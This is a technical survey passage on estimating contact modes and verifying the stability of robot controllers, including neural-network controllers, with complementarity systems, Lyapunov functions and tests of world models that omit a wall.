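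The filter still assumes that the floor is exactly where the model has it. Payne, Kong and Johnson (2022), in *The Uncertainty Aware Salted Kalman Filter*, add a guard saltation matrix, Ξ_g, for an error δ_g in the guard's position:

δx⁺ = Ξ·δx⁻ + Ξ_g·δ_g.

For the ball that lands at 2 metres per second with a coefficient of restitution of 0.5, Ξ_g has the entries 1.5 and −7.4 per second. If the floor is 1 centimetre higher than expected, the ball bounces 5 milliseconds early. Just after the predicted bounce, the real ball is 1.5 centimetres higher and 7.4 centimetres per second slower than predicted. A further term covers uncertainty in the reset map, such as an unknown slope or coefficient of restitution.

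Payne and colleagues compared the two filters in 1,000 simulated trials on each of three systems:

| System | Main uncertainty (standard deviation) | Median improvement in squared error over a run | Largest reduction in average error at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Floor height, 25 cm | 0.6% | 24% |
| Ball sliding on a circle | Radius, 25 cm | 3.6% | 35% |
| Hopping robot | Ground height, 1 cm | 54.7% | 60% |

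The benefit is small for the bouncing ball over a whole run but large for the hopper. In both cases, someone had to specify how large the error in the guard's position was likely to be.

### A finger that may or may not have landed

Both filters move the whole probability distribution through the guard at once, so they treat the finger as free until the estimate reaches the object's surface and as touching from then on. If the finger closes at 0.1 metres per second and its estimated position has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the probability that it has already touched is 16% ten milliseconds before the estimate reaches the surface and 84% ten milliseconds after. When the estimate reaches the surface, the finger is equally likely to be moving freely or pressing on the object, and a single estimate with a covariance can't represent both.

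*Saltation Matrices* names this as a main drawback of the method. A particle filter avoids it by tracking many sample states, each in its own mode. In the simple two-mode test, 2,000 samples reduced the squared error by 5.2% but took 1,736 times as long to compute. For the hopping robot, even 30,000 samples gave worse estimates than the Salted Kalman Filter and took 5,200 seconds to process 1.25 seconds of motion.

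Another option is to run one Kalman filter for each mode. The standard version assumes fixed probabilities of switching between modes, but a finger's chance of touching an object depends on how close it is. Payne and colleagues suggest making the probabilities depend on the distance to the guard. They leave detecting whether the mode has changed to future work.

### Modes that give the same readings

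Two modes are indistinguishable as long as either could have produced the same readings, within the noise, and during that time no filter can tell which one is active. Payne, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Iterative Linear Quadratic Estimation*, point out that a measurement that jumps at a mode change carries information about the mode. A measurement that stays continuous doesn't immediately reveal the change.

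The hopping robot's filter receives only the position, orientation and velocity of the robot's body, and none of these changes abruptly at touchdown because the leg is light and springy. Suppose a 1-kilogram body lands at 1 metre per second on a leg with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and a camera measures its height to within 1 centimetre. For the first 39 milliseconds, the body's height differs by less than 1 centimetre from that of a body still in free fall. An accelerometer could detect the landing sooner, because after 5 milliseconds the spring already reduces the body's downward acceleration by about 5 metres per second squared.

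The hand has several pairs like this:

| Two possible modes | Readings that agree | How long they may agree |
|---|---|---|
| Finger just above the surface, or just touching | Joint angles and estimated force | 14 ms in the momentum-observer example |
| Three real contacts, or two and a stuck sensor | All contact indicators | Until the object moves or another sensor disagrees |
| Firm grip, or slow slip | Contact indicators | Indefinitely without a slip detector, and up to 442 ms with *SlipSense* at 2 mm/s |

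An offline estimator can use later measurements to work out what happened earlier. Payne, Zhu and colleagues' estimator reduced the error near impacts by up to 63.55% compared with the Salted Kalman Filter. Such an estimator helps engineers check afterwards whether a robot stayed inside its certified set, but the controller has to act before the later measurements exist.

### Commands that are safe in either mode

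While the mode is unclear, a controller can issue only commands that are safe in every mode consistent with the readings. A finger that may have made contact can keep closing at 2 centimetres per second, which is harmless in free air and limits the force if it is touching something. An arm that may have only two fingers on an object can stay still. The 1-second wait in hold has a similar effect, though it can't reveal a stuck sensor.

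Such a command doesn't always exist. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram object from opposite sides, and its shell cracks at 5 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it up. If the object might be slipping, with a coefficient of only 0.25, each finger needs 5.9 newtons, which would crack the shell. The controller then has to lower the object onto the table, and it can only do this safely if it has kept the object close enough.

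Measurement-robust barrier functions include a bound on estimation error in the barrier condition. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that such a function may not exist if the bound is too large. For example, if a robot hand's estimate of a surface's position can be off by 2 millimetres, the hand must stay 2 millimetres away to be sure of not touching it, so it can't grasp anything.

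Lin and colleagues take a fixed controller, which may be a neural network, and calculate the states from which it stays safe under the worst possible estimation errors. In one study, where a network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, they proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the errors remained within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors in the test images.

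In their other study, the error in a rover's position estimate grew in the dark by up to 10 centimetres per second along each axis until the rover switched on its headlights. The calculation gave the latest time at which the rover could switch them on and stay safe. For the version with a grid-based controller, 10,000 random simulations from each starting state missed many unsafe states that the calculation found.

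Neither study involves contact, and both describe the estimation error as a bounded shift in the state. Mistaking one mode for another can change the equations of motion or switch off a constraint, so a bound in millimetres doesn't describe this error. The worst-case calculation could also cover every possible mode, much as Ivanov and colleagues checked every segment their predictor might select. For the grasping hand, this would account for confusion between reach, close, hold and lift, but not for slipping, which isn't one of the listed modes.

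## A cart-pole between soft walls and a proof that needs no mode sequence

If a robot hand can't detect whether its grip is firm or slipping, it can't select the certificate for the current mode. A proof that never refers to modes avoids this problem. In *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) look for one Lyapunov function that covers a robot, the things it may touch and the neural network that controls it. If they find one, the robot is stable whatever order its contacts occur in, provided the model includes every contact. One of their examples is a cart-pole, a cart that moves to keep a hinged pole upright, between two soft walls that the top of the pole can hit.

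### Walls and neurons under the same rule

Suppose the top of the pole is near a hard wall. The gap between them can't be negative, the wall can push but not pull, and it pushes only when the gap is zero. If y is the gap and λ the force, then

y ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and yλ = 0.

This is a complementarity condition, written 0 ≤ λ ⊥ y ≥ 0. Solving it together with the equations of motion determines whether the pole is touching the wall, so nobody has to specify this beforehand. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that friction can be modeled the same way, so the solution also determines whether a contact sticks or slides.

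For a soft wall, y is the gap plus λ/k, where k is the wall's stiffness and the gap is negative when the pole has pressed into the wall. If k is 1 newton per metre and the pole is 30 centimetres short of the wall, y is at least 0.3, so λ has to be zero. If the pole has instead pressed in by 20 centimetres, only a force of 0.2 newtons satisfies all three conditions.

A ReLU, a very common type of artificial neuron, computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs max(0, s). Its output λ is the only number that satisfies

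0 ≤ λ ⊥ λ − s ≥ 0.

If s is 3, an output of 0 would make λ − s negative, so λ must be 3. If s is −3, λ − s is positive for every permitted λ, so λ must be 0. The neuron follows the same equation as a soft wall with a stiffness of 1, where s is how far something has pressed into the wall.

Aydinoglu and colleagues therefore put the contact forces and the neuron outputs into a single vector λ. A neuron in the second layer takes its inputs from the first layer's outputs, which are already in λ, so a deeper network only makes the vector longer. The robot, its contacts and its controller together form a linear complementarity system:

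x⁺ = Ax + Dλ + z,

y = Ex + Fλ + c,

0 ≤ λ ⊥ y ≥ 0.

The current state is x, and x⁺ is the state one time step later. The matrices A, D, E and F and the vectors z and c hold the masses, stiffnesses, distances and network weights. In the cart-pole example, λ has 22 entries, one for each of the two walls and 20 neurons. Each entry can be zero or positive, so there are up to 2²² combinations, about 4.2 million. Listing modes would require finding which of these combinations can occur and treating each one separately.

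### A Lyapunov function with forces in it

The Lyapunov function depends on the forces and neuron outputs as well as the state:

V(x, λ) = xᵀPx + 2xᵀQλ + λᵀRλ + 2h₁ᵀx + 2h₂ᵀλ + h₃.

A solver chooses the matrices P, Q and R, the vectors h₁ and h₂, and the number h₃. If the terms with λ vanish, V is a common Lyapunov function, the same quadratic in every mode. Otherwise, V can be a different quadratic function of the state for each combination of active contacts and neurons, without anyone having to list those combinations.

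With the target at x = 0, the proof needs positive numbers α₁, α₂ and α₃ for which

α₁|x|² ≤ V(x, λ) ≤ α₂|x|² and

V(x⁺, λ⁺) − V(x, λ) ≤ −α₃|x|².

The first line relates V to the distance from the target. The second requires V to shrink by at least the fraction α₃/α₂ at every time step. Both must hold for all states and forces that satisfy the complementarity conditions.

### One neuron and one wall by hand

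Consider a slow cart that has to come to rest just touching a soft wall. Its position x is negative when it is short of the wall and positive when it presses in. A single neuron with output μ = max(0, −x) drives the cart towards the wall, and the wall pushes back with the force λ = max(0, x). Suppose that in suitable units

x⁺ = x − 0.5λ + 0.8μ,

and try V = x². The complementarity conditions provide six facts. The four quantities λ, λ − x, μ and μ + x are never negative, and the two products λ(λ − x) and μ(μ + x) are zero. Now write the decrease in V, less 0.75x², as

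V(x) − V(x⁺) − 0.75x² = 0.75(λ − x)(μ + x) + 0.05λμ − 0.25λ(λ − x) − 0.85μ(μ + x) + 0.21μ².

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. On the right, the first two terms are products of nonnegative numbers, the next two are zero, and the last is a square. V therefore falls by at least 0.75x² at each step, leaving at most a quarter of its previous value. The calculation does not require knowing whether the cart is touching the wall or whether the neuron is active.

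This technique is the S-procedure. It multiplies known facts by coefficients, subtracts them from the inequality to be proved, and checks that the remainder can't be negative. The coefficients 0.75 and 0.05 must be non-negative because they multiply quantities that may be positive, while −0.25 and −0.85 can have either sign because they multiply quantities that equal zero.

In general the remainder is a quadratic expression whose coefficients form a symmetric matrix. Requiring that this expression is never negative gives a linear matrix inequality, called linear because the unknown coefficients enter the matrix only to the first power. Standard solvers handle such problems well. The largest matrix for the cart-pole has 49 rows: 4 for the state, 22 each for λ and λ⁺, and 1 for constants.

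V may need to include the contact force λ when the wall is stiffer. If the wall's push is 2.5λ instead of 0.5λ, a cart that starts at x = 1 is thrown back to −1.5. This raises x² from 1 to 2.25, so no multiple of x² can serve as a Lyapunov function, but V = x² + 2λ² can. This V starts at 3 because the wall is pushing, falls to 2.25 when the cart has left the wall, and falls to 0.09 one step later.

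### The cart-pole, the box and the five carts

Aydinoglu and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems with contact. In each, the motor command is the sum of the outputs of a linear controller and a neural network. The network learned to imitate an optimal controller that plans several steps ahead but is slow to compute.

| | Cart-pole | Box with friction | Five carts |
|---|---|---|---|
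| Numbers in the state | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Contact variables | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Training samples | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to find V | 1.7 s | 1.6 s | 2.1 s |
| What V proves | Return to upright from every state | Arrival in a region around the target | Arrival in a region around the targets |

The linear controller would balance the cart-pole if there were no walls, but with them it fails from some states. Aydinoglu and colleagues added a neural network with two layers of 10 neurons and proved that the combined controller returns the pole to upright from every state in the model. A common quadratic Lyapunov function was enough for the proof.

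In the second example, a box slides on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1, and the contact forces are not unique. The model splits friction into two opposing parts, one for each direction. When the box is at rest and nothing pushes it, both parts can be zero, or both can be 0.3 newtons. The total is zero either way and every condition holds, so one state has many possible values of λ and possibly of V. The proof requires V to decrease for all of them. A simulator computes only one solution, and Beker and colleagues point out that which one it computes depends on its solver.

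Non-unique forces don't change how the box moves, but in other systems they can lead to different motions. In *Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts*, Várkonyi (2022) describes resting positions from which the laws of rigid contact allow a body either to stay still or to start moving. Such positions are never stable, even if a simulation shows the body at rest.

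Friction can also stop the box before it reaches its target, so no certificate can guarantee that it arrives exactly. Aydinoglu and colleagues proved the decrease only for |x|² above 0.6. If lengths are in metres, the region the box is certain to reach extends at least 77 centimetres to either side of the target.

The five carts stand in a row, each with its own motor, and push on their neighbours through soft springs when they meet. The solver found no common quadratic function, but it did find a function V that depends on the contact forces and neuron outputs. Aydinoglu and colleagues add that a common function might still exist, since their conditions are stricter than stability requires.

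### What the cart-pole certificate covers

The proof covers every order of contacts with the two walls, so a new order never requires revalidating the controller. But moving a wall or retraining the network changes the matrices, so the solver has to search again. Unlike the mode-by-mode proofs of Ivanov and colleagues, this proof has no parts that an engineer can reuse, but redoing all of it takes seconds.

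The certificate covers every state of a model whose equations are linear in the pole's angle, whereas gravity's real effect follows the sine of the angle. The linear model overstates that effect by 5% at 30 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees, so the certificate includes many states in which the equations no longer describe a real pole accurately. The method can also search for a certificate over a limited set of states, which would suit a linearised model better. Even then, someone would have to bound the linearisation error.

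The walls are also extremely soft. At a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, the weight of the 1-kilogram pole would push a wall in by almost 10 metres. A hard wall would make the pole's velocity jump to zero. The proof doesn't cover what happens between the model's time steps either. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, in which a pole travelling at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres.

The published equations have another problem. In the continuous-time cart-pole model, each wall pushes the pole away, but the discrete-time matrices reverse the sign, so each wall would pull the pole further in. The equations for the three middle carts have a similar error, because contact with the cart on the left pushes them left. These may be misprints that never reached the code. But if the solver received the matrices as printed, it certified the controller for walls that pull instead of push, and the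 proof would not reveal the mistake.

### Memory runs out at 140 neurons

Aydinoglu and colleagues measured how the cost grows with the network:

| Neurons | Computer with 8 GB of memory | Computer with 16 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 s | Not reported |
| 60 | 194.72 s | Not reported |
| 100 | Out of memory | 1,364.78 s |
| 140 | Not reported | Out of memory |

With three times as many neurons, the computation took 93 times as long. Memory limits the size of the problem, because the number of unknown coefficients can grow with the square of the number of neurons and contacts. A computer with more memory would allow larger networks, but the networks in the 2026 comparison of verification tools had up to a thousand neurons.

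A failed search does not show whether the controller is stable. The controller may be unstable, it may be stable with a Lyapunov function of another form, or V may have the right form but the facts supplied to the S-procedure may be too weak to prove stability.

Researchers have looked for more facts about ReLU neurons to use in such proofs. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses the property that doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives every quadratic constraint that holds for a layer of these neurons, but leaves open how well the full set works for large networks. According to *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025), specifying the full set for N neurons takes 2ᴺ conditions,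 which is more than a million for 20 neurons. Using the full set therefore brings back the exponential growth that Aydinoglu and colleagues avoided.

Any fast stability test will probably fail to certify some stable controllers. *Hyperlyve* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the Lyapunov function is itself a ReLU network, and proves that checking the decrease condition is co-NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

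### Larger networks on systems that touch nothing

Other methods are slower in the worst case but give clearer answers. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) checks the Lyapunov condition with a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices. The check either confirms the condition or finds a state that violates it, which training can use to improve the controller and the Lyapunov function. A failed search for a solution to a linear matrix inequality provides no such state. The mixed-integer method worked for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions.

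Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compare a network with a slower controller already known to be stable. If the largest difference between their commands is small enough, the network is stable too. This method seems to suit the cart-pole's network, which imitates an optimal controller, but it would first require a proof that the optimal controller is stable with the walls included.

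*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) notes that the 2021 method needs a piecewise linear approximation of the robot's dynamics. Its own method accepts general nonlinear dynamics and exploits the network's structure by passing bounds through it layer by layer. It also covers controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state.

Two papers stay closer to the complementarity approach. *E-Globe* (2026) describes each neuron with the same condition as Aydinoglu and colleagues, but uses it to check a network's outputs rather than a robot's motion. Once the active neurons are fixed, the remaining problem is an easily solved linear program, so the hard part is searching through the patterns of active neurons. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) adds constraints that relate a neuron's behaviour at successive time steps, which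 can make stability tests for recurrent networks less conservative.

The annual competition for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), now includes a Lyapunov problem in which the task is to verify a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a plane. A small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations replaces them, so the result holds for this network and not necessarily for the quadrotor. Aydinoglu and colleagues had noted that this kind of learned model would also fit into their complementarity system.

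### Hard impacts without a list of modes

In *Stability analysis and control of rigid-body systems with impacts and friction*, Posa, Tobenkin and Tedrake (2016) had already dealt with hard surfaces, friction and nonlinear motion, though without a neural network. They assume that a foot doesn't bounce when it lands.

Their method treats an impact as a rapid series of small pushes. The friction law limits the direction of each push. For every contact i, they require

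(∂V/∂v)·M⁻¹(nᵢ + sᵢtᵢ) ≤ 0

whenever that contact is closed and its parts are not separating. Here v is the velocity and M the inertia matrix. The vectors nᵢ and tᵢ describe how a push straight out of the surface and a push along it act on the robot, and sᵢ is the friction force as a fraction of the normal force. The condition means that no permitted push at contact i can increase V.

If two feet land together, the robot receives some mixture of pushes at both. None of these pushes increases V, so V can't increase, whichever foot's impact takes effect first. This covers the rigid body landing on two feet. A tiny error still decides which foot comes back up, but every possible outcome stays inside the certified set. The method needs one condition for each contact, and the size of the problem grows with the square of the number of contacts instead of exponentially.

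A simple example is a bean bag dropped on the floor, with V as its total energy. V is constant in flight. On landing, the floor pushes against the bag's downward motion and friction opposes its sliding, so neither force can increase V.

For more complicated robots, a program searches for a polynomial V and proves each inequality by writing an expression as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. The program adds the contact conditions using multipliers, as in the S-procedure, but these multipliers can be polynomials.

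Posa and colleagues tested the method on a rimless wheel, a set of spokes that can rock from one foot to the other through infinitely many impacts. The proof covers this Zeno behaviour, which Ivanov and colleagues had to exclude. Posa and colleagues also found starting states from which a glider perching on a wall won't hit it with its nose or lose its grip with its feet.

The largest example is a balancing robot with two feet, one motor and seven state variables. In simulation it lands, lifts off and slides many times before it settles. The program searched for a controller and a Lyapunov function together, which took 30 rounds of about 45 minutes each, or about 22 hours. The resulting controller is one smooth formula that doesn't depend on which feet are on the ground, so a late or false contact signal, which could mislead the robot hand, has no effect on it.

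The certificates also have limits. For the balancing robot, Posa and colleagues replaced the equations of motion and contact with cubic approximations. Their proofs show that the robot stays near its balanced position, but not that it eventually comes to rest there.

Várkonyi found that the method could not verify the stability of a planar rigid body resting on two contact points. He proposed using several Lyapunov functions, each of which may rise temporarily as long as its overall trend is downward. His analysis goes back to listing contact modes. Each contact point has four (free, sticking, and sliding in either direction), so two points have 16 combinations.

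### Combining a network with hard contact

Aydinoglu and colleagues prove stability for linear models with contact, using a network of up to 100 neurons. Posa and colleagues handle nonlinear models with hard impacts, but with polynomial controllers. The two approaches could in principle be combined, because *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) describes ReLU networks by polynomial equations and inequalities, the form a sum-of-squares program needs.

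This would take a lot of computation. To write a polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares, the program needs a matrix with one row for every product of up to two variables. Seven variables give 36 rows. If each of 20 neurons adds a variable, the matrix grows to 406 rows, and a network of that size is still far smaller than those in the verification contest. The computation for the balancing robot already took 22 hours without any neurons.

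Leaving the network out of the proof removes the limit on the network's size. Xia and Cosner's shield does this for systems with random impacts, for any number of contacts. Its guarantee is also stronger for starting states with a lower V. If unsafe states have a V of at least 10, a robot reaches its target safely with a probability of at least 95% if it starts where V is 0.5, and at least 90% if it starts where V is 1. But the theory requires the guard to be the zero set of one smooth function, which excludes the corner where two feet touch the ground at the same instant.

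## A cart and a wall that the model leaves out

The stability proofs for the cart-pole and the balancing robot don't need a mode sequence, but their equations have to include every surface the robot can touch. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies what happens when one surface is missing. In the main example, a planner steers a simulated cart using a model that omits a wall. The model passes a test against the true motion, but the planner then drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing until the run ends.

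The study's systems are all small simulations: the cart, a pendulum with a hard stop, and a point moving in a plane with two sticky patches. A planner controls each one, and the models are short programs, some written by hand and some by language models. None of the controllers is a trained network, so only some of the conclusions apply to learned robot controllers.

### The cart and its mode-blind model

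The cart has a position x and a velocity v, and the command a lies between −1 and 1. After each tenth of a second,

v⁺ = v + 0.1·(3a − 0.3v) and x⁺ = x + 0.1·v⁺.

If x⁺ would reach or pass the wall, the next state is instead the wall's position with zero velocity. The mode-blind model is the same program without this rule. It matches the true simulation exactly on every run that doesn't touch the wall.

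The cart starts at rest near x = 0 and runs for 80 steps. It earns about 0.3 for each step it spends left of x = −6 and about 1 for each step it spends right of x = 12. A wall somewhere between x = 2 and x = 10 blocks the cart from the larger reward, so it does best by going left.

Before anyone uses the model, it has to pass an acceptance test. The test runs the true cart N times with random commands and, at every step, compares the model's predicted next state with the true one. The model passes if no difference exceeds a set tolerance. People commonly test code world models this way. These are simulators that a language model writes as programs for a planner to search.

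### The chance of missing a rare contact

Let r be the fraction of random runs in which the cart touches the wall. A single run misses the wall with probability 1 − r. The runs are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all N runs miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

With the wall at 10, r is 0.0024. The probability that no run hits the wall is 0.79 in a test of 100 runs and 0.09 in a test of 1,000. For a 95% chance of at least one contact, N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), which is about 1,250 here and roughly 3/r whenever r is small.

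| Wall position | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 8 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 67 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | about 260 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | about 1,250 |

Aguilar Martín also checked the formula directly by repeating the 40-run test 300 times with the wall at 8. The mode-blind model passed 66.7% of the tests, and the formula predicted 66.2% from an estimate of r made for that experiment.

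Tolerances from a billionth to 0.3 gave almost the same results, because the model is exactly right until the cart touches the wall and usually very wrong when it does.

### Why the planner keeps pushing

At each step, the planner tries about 200 command sequences in its model, each 40 steps long. It carries out the first command of the best sequence and then plans again. From the start, the mode-blind model predicts a reward of 8.31 for pushing right all the way and 5.70 for pushing left, so the planner favors going right.

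Suppose the wall is at 10 and the cart has just hit it. The model predicts that a full push to the right will carry the cart past 12 in 12 steps, leaving 28 steps to collect the larger reward. Going back to −6 would take 39 of the 40 steps. The planner therefore pushes right, the wall stops the cart, and the next plan starts from the same state. The planner doesn't compare its last prediction with what happened, so it repeats the mistake until time runs out.

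The cart hit the wall in all 20 episodes at every wall position. With the wall at 10, the planner earned 0.94 on average, while the same planner with the true model earned 17.77 and random commands earned 0.53. Leaving out the wall removed 97.7% of the true-model planner's advantage over random commands. The 0.94 comes from the edge of the right-hand reward, which extends slightly past the wall. With the wall at 8, the planner earned only 0.02.

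In a longer comparison of 100 episodes at that position, the average regret was 17.72, where regret is the reward lost by using the wrong model. The pendulum and the sticky patches gave regrets of 19.96 and 19.75. The blind cart also did worse on average than random commands, but only because a few random runs happened to reach the left-hand reward. It scored higher than the random run in 86 of the 100 episodes.

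The wall's position hardly changes the loss from leaving it out of the model, but it does change the chance that a test misses it. After a 40-run test, the expected loss is almost zero with the wall at 2 and 89% of the possible gain with the wall at 10. A contact that random runs rarely reach is therefore more dangerous to leave out. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found the same relationship in games and recommends testing a model on the states its planner searches, or by letting the planner play. For the cart, one episode under the planner's control would have revealed the wall.

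### What carries over to a trained controller

The miss probability applies to any controller and any event, provided the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. It also implies that if N runs show no unexpected contact, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/N. That limit holds only for the test conditions. For example, random commands reached the wall at 10 in 0.24% of runs, but the planner reached it in every run.

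If no run touches the wall, two models that differ only at the wall make identical predictions on all the data. No score based on those predictions can favour the correct one, whatever kind of model it is. Choosing between them requires prior knowledge, such as a drawing that shows the wall.

The problem is harder for a policy trained in simulation, because the simulator itself is the mode-blind model. If the simulated floor has no cables, r is zero there, and a million simulated runs will not reveal them. Only runs on the real robot count as evidence, and they have to take place where there might be cables. At 8 seconds each, 1,250 runs take 2.8 hours, plus the time to reset the robot between them.

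The size of the loss does not generalize to other setups, because it depends on a large reward placed behind the wall and on a planner that finds it. Aguilar Martín also gave the same mode-blind models to a second planner, which refines its command sequences by the cross-entropy method. This planner seldom tried sequences that went that far, so it never hit the wall in the cart episodes and lost nothing. That was partly luck, since such a planner can also miss a real reward.

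A trained policy doesn't search a model while it runs, but its training searched a simulator for high rewards. The policy might therefore have learned a motion that passes through an obstacle missing from the simulator. These experiments don't test that.

The cart's model is also exact away from the wall, whereas every model of a real robot is slightly wrong everywhere. Its test therefore needs a tolerance large enough to allow for this error, and the effect of a gentle contact could fall within that tolerance.

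### Why an error can hide at a jump

A smooth model can't be exactly right everywhere except in one tiny region. Suppose that neither the true next state nor the model's prediction changes by more than L for each unit of change in position, velocity or command. Their difference then changes by at most 2L per unit. If they differ by η at one point, they still differ by more than the tolerance ε at every point closer than

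(η − ε) / 2L.

In k dimensions (k = 3 for the cart), these points fill a cube with volume ((η − ε)/L)^k, or somewhat less if the cube extends past the limits of the states and commands.

Without the wall, L for the cart is 1.27. In one test state near the wall, the mode-blind model has an error of 4.2. If a smooth model with the same L had an error that large, it would fail a tolerance of 0.01 everywhere within 1.65 units of that state. L would have to be about 210 for the model to fail only within 0.01 units on either side.

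This limit does not apply to the wall because the cart's velocity jumps at contact. From two almost identical states, the cart may end the next step just short of the wall, still at full speed, in one case, and hit the wall and lose all its speed in the other. No finite L covers both cases, so the mode-blind model can be perfect up to the last step before contact. A soft wall whose force grows gradually from zero does have a finite L, so the limit applies to it.

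A large volume does not guarantee a high probability of detection, since random runs may never enter it. Aguilar Martín tested this by replacing the wall at 4 with a smooth patch of extra drag. Random runs revealed the missing patch slightly more often than the missing wall, 18% against 14%. Leaving out the weaker version of the patch did not hurt the planner's performance. When the drag was twice as strong, the planner whose model left out the patch did better than the one whose model included it, which gave up too easily.

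By the same reasoning, if every point in a region lies within a distance ρ of a tested point, a passed test shows that a smooth model's error in that region is at most ε + 2Lρ. For 40 runs of the cart, ρ is 0.363 in a small region around the start. With 95% confidence, that region contains no error as large as 4.2 if L is at most 5.77, which is four and a half times the cart's own L.

The guarantee is valid, but it covers at most 1.9% of the states the planner looked up in its model. Only that share had both position and speed below 1, a range that contains the whole certified region. Most of the states were much further away, and the guarantee would not apply to a hard wall there anyway.

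### Learning contact from data

Robotics researchers had already found the same difficulty with contacts that do appear in the data. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) trained networks on a simple simulated system and varied only the stiffness of its contacts. Stiffer contacts made training harder, required more data and worsened predictions on new motions.

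An earlier method, *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020), avoided the problem by training networks to learn smoother quantities, namely the distance between two bodies and the directions in which contact forces act. The jump in velocity then follows from a complementarity condition like the one in the cart-pole proof. For the cart, the distance to the wall is the wall's position minus x, which is easy to learn even though the velocity jumps. Trained on 60 seconds of real data, the method predicted realistic impacts and sticking, and bodies did not pass through each other.

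Aguilar Martín compares both approaches on the cart. Away from the wall, a straight-line fit to data without wall contacts was accurate to about 14 decimal places, but it did not include the wall. Adding four contacts to the 3,200 data points raised its largest error away from the wall to 0.012, and it still predicted that the cart would pass through. Another learner was given the equations of motion and only had to find the threshold at which the cart stops. It located the wall exactly from three contacts, but could not locate it without any.

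Language models could also infer the rule in simple cases. They received a description of the system that omitted the wall or the pendulum's stop, along with 40 sample runs. When the runs included a contact, two versions of GPT-5.4 wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the cart's runs contained no contact, all 20 programs in the main comparison passed the test without a wall, and the planner got stuck.

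The models never recovered the correct region for the sticky patches in 156 attempts, although their data included contacts. Models given a patch's shape and centre recovered its radius every time. A robot's contact regions are usually more complicated than a circle, so observing a contact once may not be enough to model it.

Testing each program on fresh runs helped only partly. Of 650 programs that matched the runs they were written from, 40 failed on a second set of 40 runs, nearly all because the new runs contained a contact. The second set only increases N, the number of runs. With the wall at 8, the chance of missing it falls from 63% with one set to 40% with two.

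### Finding modes on a skateboard

ContactNets still needs someone to specify which bodies may touch. In *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025) train a network to sort a robot's motion into modes without labels. They apply it to a Unitree Go1 quadruped riding a skateboard, where pushing off and gliding have very different dynamics.

A mode selector network reads a short history of sensor readings and commands and picks one of K modes. Each mode has its own network that predicts the next readings and which feet will be in contact. All the networks train together to reduce prediction error. If the selector picks gliding while the robot is pushing, the prediction is poor, so training gradually assigns each kind of motion to the network that predicts it best. A penalty discourages the selector from spreading its probability over several modes.

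The controller is trained by reinforcement learning and also receives the active network's internal summary of the motion. On the real robot, coloured lights showed the selected mode. Liu and colleagues report that the robot skated on slopes, carpets and pavements, and with extra loads. When potholes trapped its front leg and both hind legs lost contact with the board, it jumped back on. They describe the selected modes as consistent with human intuition. These results show the modes are useful for control, but they don't measure how often the selector is wrong.

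The method sets no minimum for how often a mode must appear and gives no guarantee for rare modes. A mode that makes up one step in a million adds almost nothing to the average prediction error, so giving it its own network would barely reduce that error. A mode that never appears adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also assume that the maximum number of modes is known, and they train on the true foot contacts. If the board hits a kerb that was never in the training data, the selector still has to choose one of its K modes.

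### Stability guarantees with unknown modes

Statistical methods can give a guarantee without identifying the modes at all. Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, consider systems of the form

x⁺ = Aᵢx,

where i is the current mode. They know neither the matrices Aᵢ nor which mode is active. They know only the number of state variables and an upper limit on the number of modes.

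Stability depends on the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any mode sequence can produce. If it is below 1, the system is stable under every sequence. To estimate it, Kenanian and colleagues observe short runs from random starting states and look for a matrix P and the smallest γ for which

(x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ ≤ γ²·xᵀPx

holds in all the data. This is a common Lyapunov function if γ is below 1 and the inequality also holds for everything outside the data. They therefore increase γ to allow for states and modes the sample may have missed, which gives an upper bound on the growth rate at a chosen level of confidence. More data makes the bound tighter.

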